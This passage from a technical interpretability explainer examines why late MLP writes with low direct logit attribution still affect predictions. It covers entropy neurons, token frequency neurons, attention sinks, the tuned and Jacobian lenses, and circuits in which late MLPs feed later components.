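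It isn't settled why training produces an effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly sets entries to zero during training and so encourages a network to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and Stolfo and colleagues don't claim that entropy neurons need dropout.

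### Ablation with a live and a frozen scale

The central experiment ablates each neuron in two ways, both of which replace its activation with its average over a large sample of text. In the first, the final LayerNorm recomputes its scale from the changed residual stream, as it normally would. In the second, the scale keeps its value from before the ablation. Because the neurons are in the last layer, no other component can react, so any difference between the two results must come from the scale.

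Stolfo and colleagues measured both effects on 25,600 tokens of web text. For each token, they recorded how much the ablation changed the loss, which is the negative log probability of the actual next token. They then averaged the absolute changes. The version with a live scale gives the total effect (TE), and the one with a frozen scale gives the direct effect (DE).

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, TE and DE were about the same. For the six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some of the six DE was only a small part of TE. In Stolfo and colleagues' plot of every neuron in the layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest 1 − DE/TE.

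The frozen-scale test covers a case that LogitVar can miss, in which an entropy neuron works by strongly raising or lowering a few likely tokens. Freezing the scale would leave that effect in place, so DE would be close to TE. The test also shows that natural variation in these neurons' activations matters on ordinary text, which the earlier work had left open.

The figure 1 − DE/TE describes how much of a neuron's effect goes through the normalisation, but it isn't a true percentage because it can be negative. If a neuron's direct effect raises the loss by 0.03 on every token and its effect on the scale lowers the loss by 0.01, then DE is 0.03, TE is 0.02 and the figure is −0.5. A value near 0.8 therefore means that most of the effect disappears when the scale is frozen, not that exactly four fifths of it came through the scale.

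Ablating one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small also had a small effect, typically changing the loss by a few hundredths or less. The experiment tested single neurons, whereas a DLA score for an MLP block covers thousands of them. Some entropy neurons raise confidence while others lower it, so their effects on the scale may partly cancel across the block. Ordinary neurons also affect the scale, because they change the length of the residual stream. To measure how much of a whole block's effect goes through the normalisation, a researcher has to ablate the block twice, once letting the scale change and once holding it fixed.

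### Entropy neurons in other models

Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. They took the bottom 40 of 4,096 directions as the effective null space and found a separate group of last-layer neurons that write mainly into it and affect the output through the scale. In a test on 4,000 tokens, these neurons changed the output's entropy but rarely changed the top token. In their plot of the whole layer, no neuron changed the top token on more than about 1.5% of tokens.

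Entropy neurons were also found in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models, but the strength of the effect varied. The value of 1 − DE/TE, the share of a neuron's total effect that disappears when the normalisation scale is frozen, was about 0.8 for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 0.3 to 0.4 in the Pythia models and Gemma. So even for the neurons that fit the account best, more than half of the effect in those models remained when the scale was frozen, and direct logit attribution on the right tokens would detect that part.

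Stolfo and colleagues suggested that differences in architecture and training might be responsible, but the dropout comparison was their only test of this. Post-training doesn't seem to remove entropy neurons, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same ones in models before and after it.

### Other uses of the same directions

A high ρ does not by itself show that a neuron acts through the final normalisation. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the bottom 5% of the unembedding's singular directions in the LLaMA2 models, which he called dark because they barely show up in the logit lens. He expected models to use these directions to store information about the text without disturbing the next prediction, but found that they had a different use.

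In the 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model, Cancedda filtered the output of one MLP at a time, removing the "dark" directions, which W_U picks up weakly, and measured the loss on 405 prompts. Filtering the MLP in layer 0 or layer 3 raised the loss far more than filtering any other. At the first token of the text, the layer 3 MLP writes a very long vector that is almost entirely dark. The vector remains there until the last few layers, where other components write its negative and replace it.

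This vector serves as an attention sink. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to some position, and it attends to the first token. It also copies from that position, so it helps if what it copies barely affects the logits.

To check that this was the main use of dark directions, Cancedda swapped the weakly read parts of the stream between different texts, at the same position and layer. The first token is identical in every text, so the swap changed every position except the first. Including the dark directions in the swap did no special damage. When he removed those directions from the first token alone, the damage returned.

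However, the swap is weaker evidence about the normalisation. Replacing one dark vector with another of similar length barely changes the length of the stream, and so barely changes S. The test could therefore largely miss a late MLP that used dark directions to adjust the scale. The filtering results are more relevant because removing the dark part of a write does change the length. They suggest that in this model no late MLP depends on dark writes nearly as much as the layer 3 MLP does, at least for the average loss.

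No attention block follows the last MLP, so attention sinks cannot explain its writes into the effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues restricted their study to last-layer neurons for this reason. A write from an earlier MLP into that space might change the final scale, serve as an attention sink or carry information that a later block uses, and we cannot tell which from ρ.

### What a change of scale does to the loss

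Training can favour lowering confidence on every prediction because this reduces the loss on wrong predictions far more than it raises the loss on correct ones. Suppose one token's logit is 10 higher than another's, and a write raises S by 5%, which shrinks the gap to about 9.5. The loss rises from 0.00005 to 0.00007 if the higher-scoring token is correct, and falls from 10 to 9.5 if the other token is. The write therefore lowers the average loss even if the model is wrong in only one such case out of ten thousand.

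With more than two tokens, the formula for log probability from the previous section gives the same result. When S grows by a small fraction ε, each logit falls by ε times its own value. The log probability of token t then changes by about

−ε × (logit_t − the probability-weighted average logit)

Tokens with above-average logits lose probability and the rest gain it. A write with a DLA score of zero can therefore raise the correct token's probability considerably if the model had ranked that token low.

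One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in layer 11, counting layers from 0), has this effect on natural text. Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation, resetting it to its average whenever it rose above that value. Clipping lowered the loss slightly where the model had been right and raised it sharply in some places where the model had been confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activity keeps the loss from rising even higher. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B has a similar effect.

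### Entropy neurons in repeated text

A model can predict repeated text with confidence because it can copy what followed last time. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages from the web and ran GPT-2 Small on the result. Loss and entropy fell steeply in the second half, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

They then clipped each neuron during the second half at its average from the first half. Clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. The entropy of repeated text is already low, so a large percentage change can be a small absolute one. Clipping two of the other neurons raised the entropy slightly, so they had been raising the model's confidence. In 1,000 natural texts that contained a repeated phrase of six tokens, neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect,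 but clipping it lowered the entropy by at most 20%.

A different neuron, 11.2870, is active mainly at the start of a repetition, where copying is most likely to be wrong. For example, after "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." might be followed by a different name.

Stolfo and colleagues also traced what activates neuron 11.2378. When they forced the main induction head, in layer 5, to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation in repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. Disabling two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level in the first half of the text. But when they replaced the main head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. Most of the head's effect on the neuron therefore comes from a general signal that the text is repeating, rather than from information about which token comes next.

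The induction heads don't seem to activate the neuron directly, and their direct contribution to its input often worked against activating it. Strong direct contributions came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and one attention head in layer 11, although Stolfo and colleagues present this part of the circuit as preliminary. If this part is right, an MLP a few layers from the end can change the model's confidence by activating an entropy neuron, which then changes S. DLA leaves out both steps. In the four-term accounting, most of the effect appears in the scale term, even though the earlier MLP affects the scale through a later MLP.

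### Token frequency neurons

Last-layer neurons can also adjust confidence without changing the scale. Stolfo and colleagues described a second group, token frequency neurons, which shift the output towards or away from the unigram distribution. This distribution gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text.

The unigram distribution is a sensible fallback when the context gives little help. The output of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model tended to be closer to this distribution when the model was less certain. The correlation between the output's entropy and its distance from the unigram distribution was −0.63.

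To find neurons that control this distance, Stolfo and colleagues took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average over the vocabulary, which gave a vector, v_freq, with one entry per token. They ablated each neuron, then adjusted the logits to restore their original component along v_freq. If the adjustment undid much of the neuron's effect on the loss, the neuron had been acting by making common tokens more or less likely. This was the case for the five neurons they selected in this model, and they found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and a larger Pythia model.

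Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons act directly on the logits. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 × v_freq to the logits. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, their log frequencies differ by 6.9, so the common token gains 0.69 logits on the rare one, which doubles its odds relative to the rare one. This can change the top token when the leading logits are close.

DLA registers the effect of a token frequency neuron, but it gives a score of zero to a token whose log frequency is exactly average, even though that token's probability changes as common tokens become more or less likely. Taking a near-zero score to mean that the neuron doesn't affect the prediction would therefore be a misreading. Freezing the normalisation scale would barely reduce the neuron's effect.

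When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M becomes more active on ordinary text, the model's output moves closer to the unigram distribution, even though the neuron lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that the model usually predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so lowering their logits brings the output closer to the unigram distribution. On repeated text, the same neuron makes the model more confident instead of less.

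More recent work suggests that the neurons are only part of a broader mechanism. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in the residual stream that reproduces the unigram distribution when unembedded. They could find it using only the unembedding matrix and token counts, without running the model. The direction was present in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model they examined, from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. The final residual stream became less aligned with it as the model read more of a coherent passage, but stayed strongly aligned when they shuffled the words.

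Liu and colleagues argue that any neuron or attention head that writes along this direction changes how much the model relies on token frequency. In one test, weakening the direction's contribution improved a small Llama model's score on school mathematics problems, and strengthening it lowered the score. This direction acts through the unembedding, unlike the directions that entropy neurons use. Cancedda noted that in LLaMA2 the direction with the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency, which puts it at the opposite end of the singular value ranking from the effective null space.

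The two kinds of neuron also differ in their effects at the extreme. If S keeps growing, all logits approach zero and the output approaches a uniform distribution over tokens, whereas strong reliance on token frequency produces common words.

### Why a common rescaling cannot choose a different top token

A last-layer write that acts only through the scale multiplies every logit by the same factor, which keeps them in order. It can therefore make the top token more or less likely but cannot replace it. Such a write doesn't change the text when the model always outputs its top token, but it can change sampled text and the measured loss.

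LayerNorm's learned bias allows a small exception, because the model adds it after the division. Suppose the rescaled part of the logits favours A by 0.5 and the bias favours B by 0.3, so A's logit is higher by 0.2. If S doubles, the rescaled part favours A by only 0.25, and B's logit is now higher by 0.05. This requires the top two logits to be close and the bias to favour the lower one. It cannot happen in the LLaMA2 models, since their RMSNorm has no bias.

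Entropy neurons in real models also write a little outside the effective null space. If ablating one changes the top token, the loss of this small direct effect on the logits may be responsible, especially if the two leading tokens were nearly tied. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons makes models switch between facts given in the prompt and facts stored in their weights more often than ablating random neurons does. Rescaling the final logits alone could not cause such a switch if the model always outputs its top token.

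For an MLP before the last layer, the limit applies only to its effect on the final scale. Every later block also normalises its own input, so a large write into the effective null space shrinks everything else those blocks receive. The blocks may then activate different neurons or attend to different tokens, and their writes can change the top token. This effect involves normalisation, but it reaches the logits through the later blocks.

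The final scale is also one source of self-repair. Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so dividing by the scale enlarges what remains. Models may have little need for the scale to vary, however. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without this division, with little increase in loss, and the entropy neurons became inactive.

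## The view that later layers translate the write into output coordinates

The third explanation is that a late MLP's write already carries information about the next token, but in directions that the unembedding W_U barely reads. On this view, later blocks routinely read such writes and add vectors that W_U does pick up, so the information reaches the logits indirectly. They do this in much the same way regardless of the text.

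In the toy model from the previous section, an MLP that writes (0, 0, 4) has a DLA score of zero for both tokens. Suppose a later block always adds half of the third entry to the first entry, which sets token A's logit. The block then writes (2, 0, 0), raising A's logit by 2 before the division by S. DLA attributes this increase to the later block, although deleting the MLP would also remove it.

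If later blocks translate a write, a single matrix should describe what they do to it on most texts. If a later block instead adds 2 on one text, subtracts 2 on another and does nothing on a third, it is responding to the write in context, which is the fourth explanation. The two explanations differ in degree, because no nonlinear block behaves identically on every input. Most of the evidence for translation comes from methods that look for a single matrix of this kind. None of this evidence can apply to the final MLP, because no block follows it.

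### The tuned lens

The logit lens gave sensible predictions for GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it works much less well on other models. On a sample passage, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

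Even where the lens gave plausible tokens, it systematically favoured some of them. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's own average probabilities. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

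One possible cause is that the blocks the lens skips add a vector whose average is far from zero, and the lens leaves that average out. Another is that the model uses different directions for the same information at different depths. Belrose and colleagues found signs of the second cause in the covariance matrices of the residual stream, which describe how its entries vary together. Matrices from layers further apart were less alike, even when the few entries that varied most were excluded. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it.

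Their tuned lens corrects for both causes by learning a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output, and leaves the model unchanged. The tuned lens predicted that output much better than the logit lens, with much less bias. A matrix trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers too, with a modest loss of accuracy, which suggests the coordinates mostly change gradually.

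The constant b is the same with or without a single write m, so m's contribution to the adjusted stream is A m. An improvement that comes from b is therefore not evidence of translation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens had a matrix close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant.

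The matrix can also indicate an effect where there is none. Suppose an early block writes the answer into the first entry of the stream, and an MLP always writes a copy into the third entry, which no later block reads. Training may still give the third entry some weight in A, because that entry predicts the output. W_U A m then attributes an effect to the MLP that it doesn't have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about decoders in general: information one can extract from a model's activations may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on anything later.

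Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the directions their lens relies on most. Deleting those directions tended to disrupt the model's output disproportionately. This supports the lens as a whole, but its result for a particular write can still reflect a correlation rather than that write's effect on the output.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the learned matrix with an average derivative. On any one text, the factors I + J₁, I + J₂ and so on from the first section multiply to a single matrix, the derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at the chosen layer. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over many texts and positions:

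J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at position t′. The average covers every source position t and every target position t′ ≥ t, because attention lets a stream affect later positions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to training data. They ran the model forwards once per sequence, then backwards once for each entry of the final stream. Each backward pass gives the derivative of one entry with respect to every earlier stream.

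The result is one square matrix per layer, and the readout is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives back the logit lens.

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens doesn't give weight to a direction just because it correlates with the output. For example, suppose no later block reads the third entry of the residual stream. J_ℓ then maps that entry only to the third entry of the final stream. If W_U doesn't read it there either, the entry adds nothing to any token's score in W_U J_ℓ h.

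Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues numbered layers as percentages of depth. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they often named things the model was working out. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments below layer 58.

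After about layer 92, the readouts switch to the token that the model is about to output. In one test, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", "orange" was the top readout over a range of layers. In the final layers, the top readout was "edly", which completes the word "crookedly".

In this switch, different content took over. Nothing turned "orange" into "edly", although the change resembles translation into output coordinates. The example also shows a limit of the lens, which gives a high score for "orange" to a write that promotes "orange" on average, even on a text where the model isn't about to output it. The lens estimates what a write tends to promote over many texts, now or later, and through most of the network it was even worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token.

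Interventions provide better evidence. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as Mars, and removed the stream's component along the direction each lens assigns to that step. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the answer to fit the new concept more often when the directions came from the Jacobian lens. So W_U alone picks out some directions that affect the output less well. However, these experiments edited the whole stream, not the write of one MLP.

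### Applying the lens to one MLP write

Let W_U m stand for the list of dot products of m with every token's unembedding column. Dividing it by S gives the write's DLA scores. Dividing W_U J m by S instead gives an estimate of the write's effect after the later blocks have processed it, where J is the lens matrix for the stream just after the MLP. Because every block adds to the stream, J contains the identity. Writing it as I + K splits the estimate in two:

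W_U J m = W_U m + W_U K m

DLA measures the first term. The second term is the average effect through later blocks. If the translation view is right, this term should be large for MLPs that affect the prediction despite a low DLA score. In the toy model, W_U m is (0, 0) and W_U J m is (2, 0).

The later block might also erase the original write by adding (0, 0, −4). Then J m would be (2, 0, 0) instead of (2, 0, 4), but the token scores would be the same. Separate tests are needed to tell whether later blocks rotate the write into directions the unembedding uses, or leave it in place and add a new write in those directions.

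The published lens isn't quite suited to this comparison because it mixes the effect on the current prediction with effects on later ones, whereas DLA covers only the current one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tried a version restricted to t′ = t, which gave broadly similar results and is the right one to use here. Their standard lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped one block before the end, because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. That lens therefore leaves out any translation the last block performs.

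The overall size of J matters too. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the released code sums the derivatives over later positions, although the published formula averages them. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, which act as attention sinks. At the last layer, a stream affects only its own position, so the sum gives the identity. A uniform average over all 8,256 pairs of positions in a 128-token text would give the identity divided by 64.5. This scaling would not change the ranking of tokens, because the readout normalises J h, but it would make W_U J m far too small to compare with W_U m.

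For the same reason, one should not put m alone through the full readout. Normalising J m removes its length, so a write a hundred times smaller would produce the same probabilities. Dividing J m by the S from the actual run avoids this.

### Jacobians for a single text

For a small change on one text, the ordinary derivative on that text is more accurate than an averaged matrix. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used a different matrix, which he called the detached Jacobian. He froze the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each neuron's activation function at their values for a given input. What remains is linear, so multiplying the input embeddings by the resulting matrices reproduces the model's final vector. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the relative error was about one part in a million at 32-bit precision.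 Golden also applied the method to single layers and single MLP blocks.

The detached Jacobian reproduces the output almost exactly, but only for the text from which it was computed. Like DLA, it accurately divides up the output of that run but doesn't predict what happens when a write is removed. Suppose a later neuron's activation function is x · sigmoid(x), and its input is 2, of which the MLP's write contributed 1. Its activation is 1.76. The detached Jacobian freezes the sigmoid at 0.88 and so attributes 0.88 to the write. Removing the write lowers the input to 1 and the activation to 0.73, a drop of 1.03. The ordinary derivative predicts a drop of 1.09.

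| Matrix | How researchers obtain it | Where it applies | Main weakness for scoring a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens, A | Train it to match the model's final output | All texts, approximately | Can credit correlations |
| Jacobian lens, J | Average the derivative over many texts | All texts, approximately | Can hide effects that depend on context |
| Ordinary Jacobian | Take the derivative on one text | Small changes to that text's activations | Can fail when a whole write is removed |
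| Detached Jacobian | Freeze the nonlinear parts on one text | That text's unchanged run | Leaves out changes in attention and activation |

If the averaged and ordinary Jacobians gave very different results for the same write, that would show that later blocks process the write differently in this context than they usually do.

### What the average can hide

Suppose the later block in the toy model adds half of the third entry to the first on half of all texts and subtracts it on the other half. The MLP's write then raises or lowers A's logit by 2 on every text, but the derivatives average to the identity, so the lens scores the write at zero. The lens can also overstate an effect. If the block adds five times the third entry on a tenth of texts and nothing on the rest, the average factor is again 0.5. The lens then gives an effect of 2 on every text, but the true effect is 20 on a tenth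 of them and zero on the rest.

Ostrow and colleagues, whose work Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise, found that the lens favours directions whose effects stay consistent across contexts. It therefore detects translation reasonably well but is poor at detecting effects that depend on context. A refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and averages the derivative within each. It then combines the eight resulting matrices into one, using weights fitted to tasks with a known intermediate step. The combined matrix is still the same for every text, so the eight separate matrices would be more useful for finding out how much a write's effect varies.

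Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analysed the lens's error mathematically. They compared the average derivative with the least-squares slope, the matrix that best predicts the final stream (averaged over present and future positions) from the intermediate one. By Stein's lemma, the two are equal if the intermediate streams follow a Gaussian distribution. Otherwise they differ. Even the least-squares slope leaves an error, because a linear map can't reproduce a nonlinear function. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the layer approached the output, which supports using the lens on late MLPs.

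For example, suppose a neuron's activation equals its input when the input is positive and is zero otherwise. The input is near −1 on 90% of texts and near 9 on the other 10%. The average derivative is 0.1, because the neuron is active on only a tenth of the texts, but the least-squares slope is 0.9. If removing a write takes the input from 9 to 0, the activation falls by 9. The predicted fall is 0.9 using the average derivative and 8.1 using the least-squares slope. The Jacobian lens can therefore badly underestimate the effect of writes that act through neurons that activate rarely but strongly.

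Like the tuned lens, the least-squares slope picks up correlations, so it isn't the right target for measuring a write's effect. A gap between the slope and the Jacobian lens's matrix is therefore not necessarily a fault in the Jacobian lens. Yan and colleagues calculate the total error by adding the squared size of this gap to the squared error from curvature. That sum is correct only if the entries of the stream are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is far from true in the models that Belrose and colleagues examined. The finding that each error shrinks with depth is more reliable than the total.

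Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average, using the squared size of its derivative. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total, and this concentration increased towards the output. Keeping only the top 10% to 20% of positions made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts. In later layers, a position's effect on itself was especially prominent, partly because the identity contributes to every such pair even if the later blocks do nothing.

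The Jacobian lens also omits the final normalisation's response to the write, because the derivative ends at the final stream, before the division by S. For small changes, one can add this response using the formula from the first section, with J m as the change in the final stream. Without this correction, a last-layer entropy neuron scores near zero under both DLA and the Jacobian lens.

### How much translation remains in late layers

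The logit lens fails most clearly in early and middle layers, where many blocks remain to change the coordinates. A late MLP has few blocks after it, and at the last layer the Jacobian J is the identity, so the Jacobian lens adds nothing to DLA there.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how much the two lenses differ at each depth. For each token, they computed the cosine between its unembedding column and the direction the Jacobian lens assigns to it. The average was near zero in the first third of the network, reached about 0.7 by layer 58 and approached 1 in the final few layers. The two lenses' readouts also grew steadily more alike from about layer 62. Late MLPs, those in the last quarter of the network, therefore write at depths where the coordinates are already close to those of the output.

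Even when the two sets of coordinates are close overall, DLA can miss an individual MLP's write. If the cosine between a token's Jacobian lens direction and its unembedding column is 0.9, the component of the lens direction perpendicular to the column has 44% of the direction's full length. An MLP that wrote entirely along this component would have a DLA score of zero for the token, but its Jacobian lens score would be 44% of the maximum for a write of that length. We can't tell from the average cosine over the vocabulary whether late MLPs write this way, so we have to calculate W_U K m for each MLP and check the result by ablation.

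Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured the change of coordinates by fitting linear maps from each layer's activations to the model's input embeddings and to its final-layer activations, using 128,000 tokens of web text. They then calculated how much rotation each map contained. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, the sharp rotation towards the output coordinates happened at the first layer.

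Chang and Bergen also searched for small sets of weights that could make the simplest predictions, those that depend only on the current token, with all other weights set to zero. These sets were concentrated in the first MLP block, and they often reproduced the same early turn.

This is evidence against a large, general translation near the end of those models. A smaller one is still possible, because the measure is the median rotation over all directions, and rotating only a few would barely change it. Belrose and colleagues often saw the covariance change sharply at the final layer, which also suggests that the last block does something unusual. But a block can change the covariance by adding large new vectors, even if it leaves every existing vector unchanged.

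### Directions that part between prompts

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, report a much larger rotation in later layers, but of a different kind. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones at every layer. The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, began to separate in the middle layers, and were nearly opposite by the later layers. The same happened when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint.

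These directions are averages of the whole stream, which is a sum of writes, so they can rotate even if no individual write rotates. Suppose both directions start as (1, 0). In the lying condition, one block adds (−1, 1) to the difference between true and false statements, which makes it (0, 1). Another block then adds (−1, −1), which makes it (−1, 0). The direction has rotated 180 degrees, but each write is still in the stream unchanged.

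Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of selected attention heads during honest runs with those heads' average outputs from lying runs. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answer, and the rotation grew along with that change. They concluded that the rotation and the change in the answer probably have a common cause, but did not claim that the rotation produces the lie.

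If anything, the result counts against a fixed translation of this information. A matrix maps parallel directions to parallel directions, so if the later layers had applied the same matrix to the stream in both conditions, the two directions would have stayed parallel to the end. Later components therefore responded to context, either by processing the same information differently depending on the instruction or by bringing in new information from other positions through attention heads.

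## The view that later components read the write and respond to it

The fourth explanation is that a late MLP writes an input that some later component needs. The later component combines this write with other information in the residual stream, and only the result points along directions that W_U turns into token scores. Because the result depends on the rest of the stream, the same write can have different effects on different texts.

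In the toy model from the previous sections, the first two entries of the stream set the logits of tokens A and B, and neither logit uses the third entry. Suppose a later neuron's activation is the third entry minus three times the second, or zero if that is negative. The neuron adds twice its activation to the first entry. If an MLP writes (0, 0, 4) into the stream (3, 1, 0), the neuron's activation is 4 − 3 = 1, which raises A's logit by 2 before the division by S. If the stream is (3, 2, 0), the same write gives 4 − 6 = −2, so the neuron stays inactive and A's logit doesn't change. The MLP's DLA score is zero in both cases.

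Attention heads can respond too, by copying the write to another position or by attending to different positions because of it. A later component can also erase the write by adding its negative.

### Late MLPs that feed later MLPs

GPT-2 Small provides a well-studied example of late MLPs feeding into each other. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested the model on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a two-digit number greater than 32. Across 10,000 such prompts, the model gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

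To trace how the model does this, they copied each prompt, changed the start year in the copy to end in 01, and used path patching to send a component's response to that copy along chosen routes. They first patched the routes that run straight to the logits. One attention head and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, the last four of the model's 12 layers, contributed most along these routes. They then patched routes that pass through MLP 11 and found that it relied mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLPs 9 and 10 also relied heavily on earlier MLPs.

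MLPs 8, 9 and 10 therefore affect the prediction both directly and through later MLPs, and DLA measures only the direct effect. But none of them has a DLA score of zero. When Hanna and colleagues unembedded the outputs of MLPs 9 and 10, the results clearly favoured years after the start year.

They tested the whole circuit by giving the original prompt to the routes they had identified and the 01 version to everything else. The model kept 89.5% of its preference for valid years. When they swapped the two prompts, it preferred invalid years. This is good evidence for the routes as a set, but it doesn't show how much of the effect passes from one MLP to another.

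Unembedding the outputs of the attention heads in the same circuit gives the start year the highest score of any token, although the start year is always a wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the heads supply the start year to the MLPs, which then raise the scores of the years after it. Someone who looked only at the heads' direct scores might conclude that the heads were causing errors.

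### Writes that a head carries to another position

If an MLP writes m at an earlier position, a head can copy it to the position where the model makes its prediction. Leaving aside the normalisation at the head's input, the write then adds

α (u_t · W_OV m) / S

to the logit of token t. Here α is the head's attention weight on the earlier position, and W_OV is the fixed matrix by which the head multiplies what it copies. This matrix can turn a direction that the unembedding barely reads into one that it reads strongly. To see what the write contributes by this route, a researcher has to apply W_OV before W_U.

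In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this for multiple-choice questions in the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They found a group of heads that attend from the final position to the label of the correct answer (A, B, C or D) and copy its letter. To find where these heads get the letter, they multiplied each MLP's output at the label positions by a head's W_OV and then by W_U. Many MLPs contributed, mostly after layer 15, and the signal for the letter grew steadily with depth. An MLP's contribution varied from head to head, which suggests that the heads read partly different directions.

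This shows that the combined readout finds a signal, but Lieberum and colleagues don't report a comparison with the unembedding alone, so it doesn't show that the unembedding would have missed that signal. In addition, the MLPs that supplied the letter were in the early and middle layers, and the calculation assumes that the head attends entirely to one label.

In the same study, Lieberum and colleagues measured the total effects of the 45 components with the largest direct effects on the correct letter (32 heads and 13 MLPs). Direct and total effects agreed only loosely. Head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. It gathers information from the text of the correct answer and writes it at the final position, where the letter-copying heads use it to select which label to attend to.

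A small change in attention can have a large effect on the logits. Suppose a head attends equally to labels A and B, and would add 4 to a label's logit if it attended to that label alone. It therefore adds 2 to each. If an MLP's write at the final position raises the head's attention score for A by 2, softmax changes the attention weights to 0.88 and 0.12, and the head adds 3.52 to A's logit and 0.48 to B's. This raises A's logit by about 3 relative to B's, and DLA attributes all of that change to the head. The formula above would also miss this effect, because it holds α fixed.

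### Interpreting a write by where it goes

W_U is the right matrix for interpreting a write only along the direct path to the logits. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) built a method around this point in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method translates a small transformer into a program that represents every path through the model, then deletes the parts that make little difference to the model's predictions. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full program had 16,201,616 lines, but three lines were enough to match the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

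How to interpret an MLP's output depends on which paths remain. Researchers look at which tokens the output promotes if it goes to the unembedding, and at which pairs of positions it matches if a later head uses it to decide where to attend. Huang and colleagues present this as a correction to the logit lens, which leaves out effects that reach the logits through later components.

The algebra supports their criticism, but their experiments provide little evidence about late MLPs in language models. The models they tested had at most four layers and learned tasks such as sorting numbers and matching brackets. In the bracket-matching program, the MLP's output goes straight to the logits, so the plain unembedding would have worked. The method also replaces every normalisation with a fixed linear operation, so it cannot capture effects that act through the normalisation scale. It failed on all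 the models that couldn't handle inputs longer than those in training, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program.

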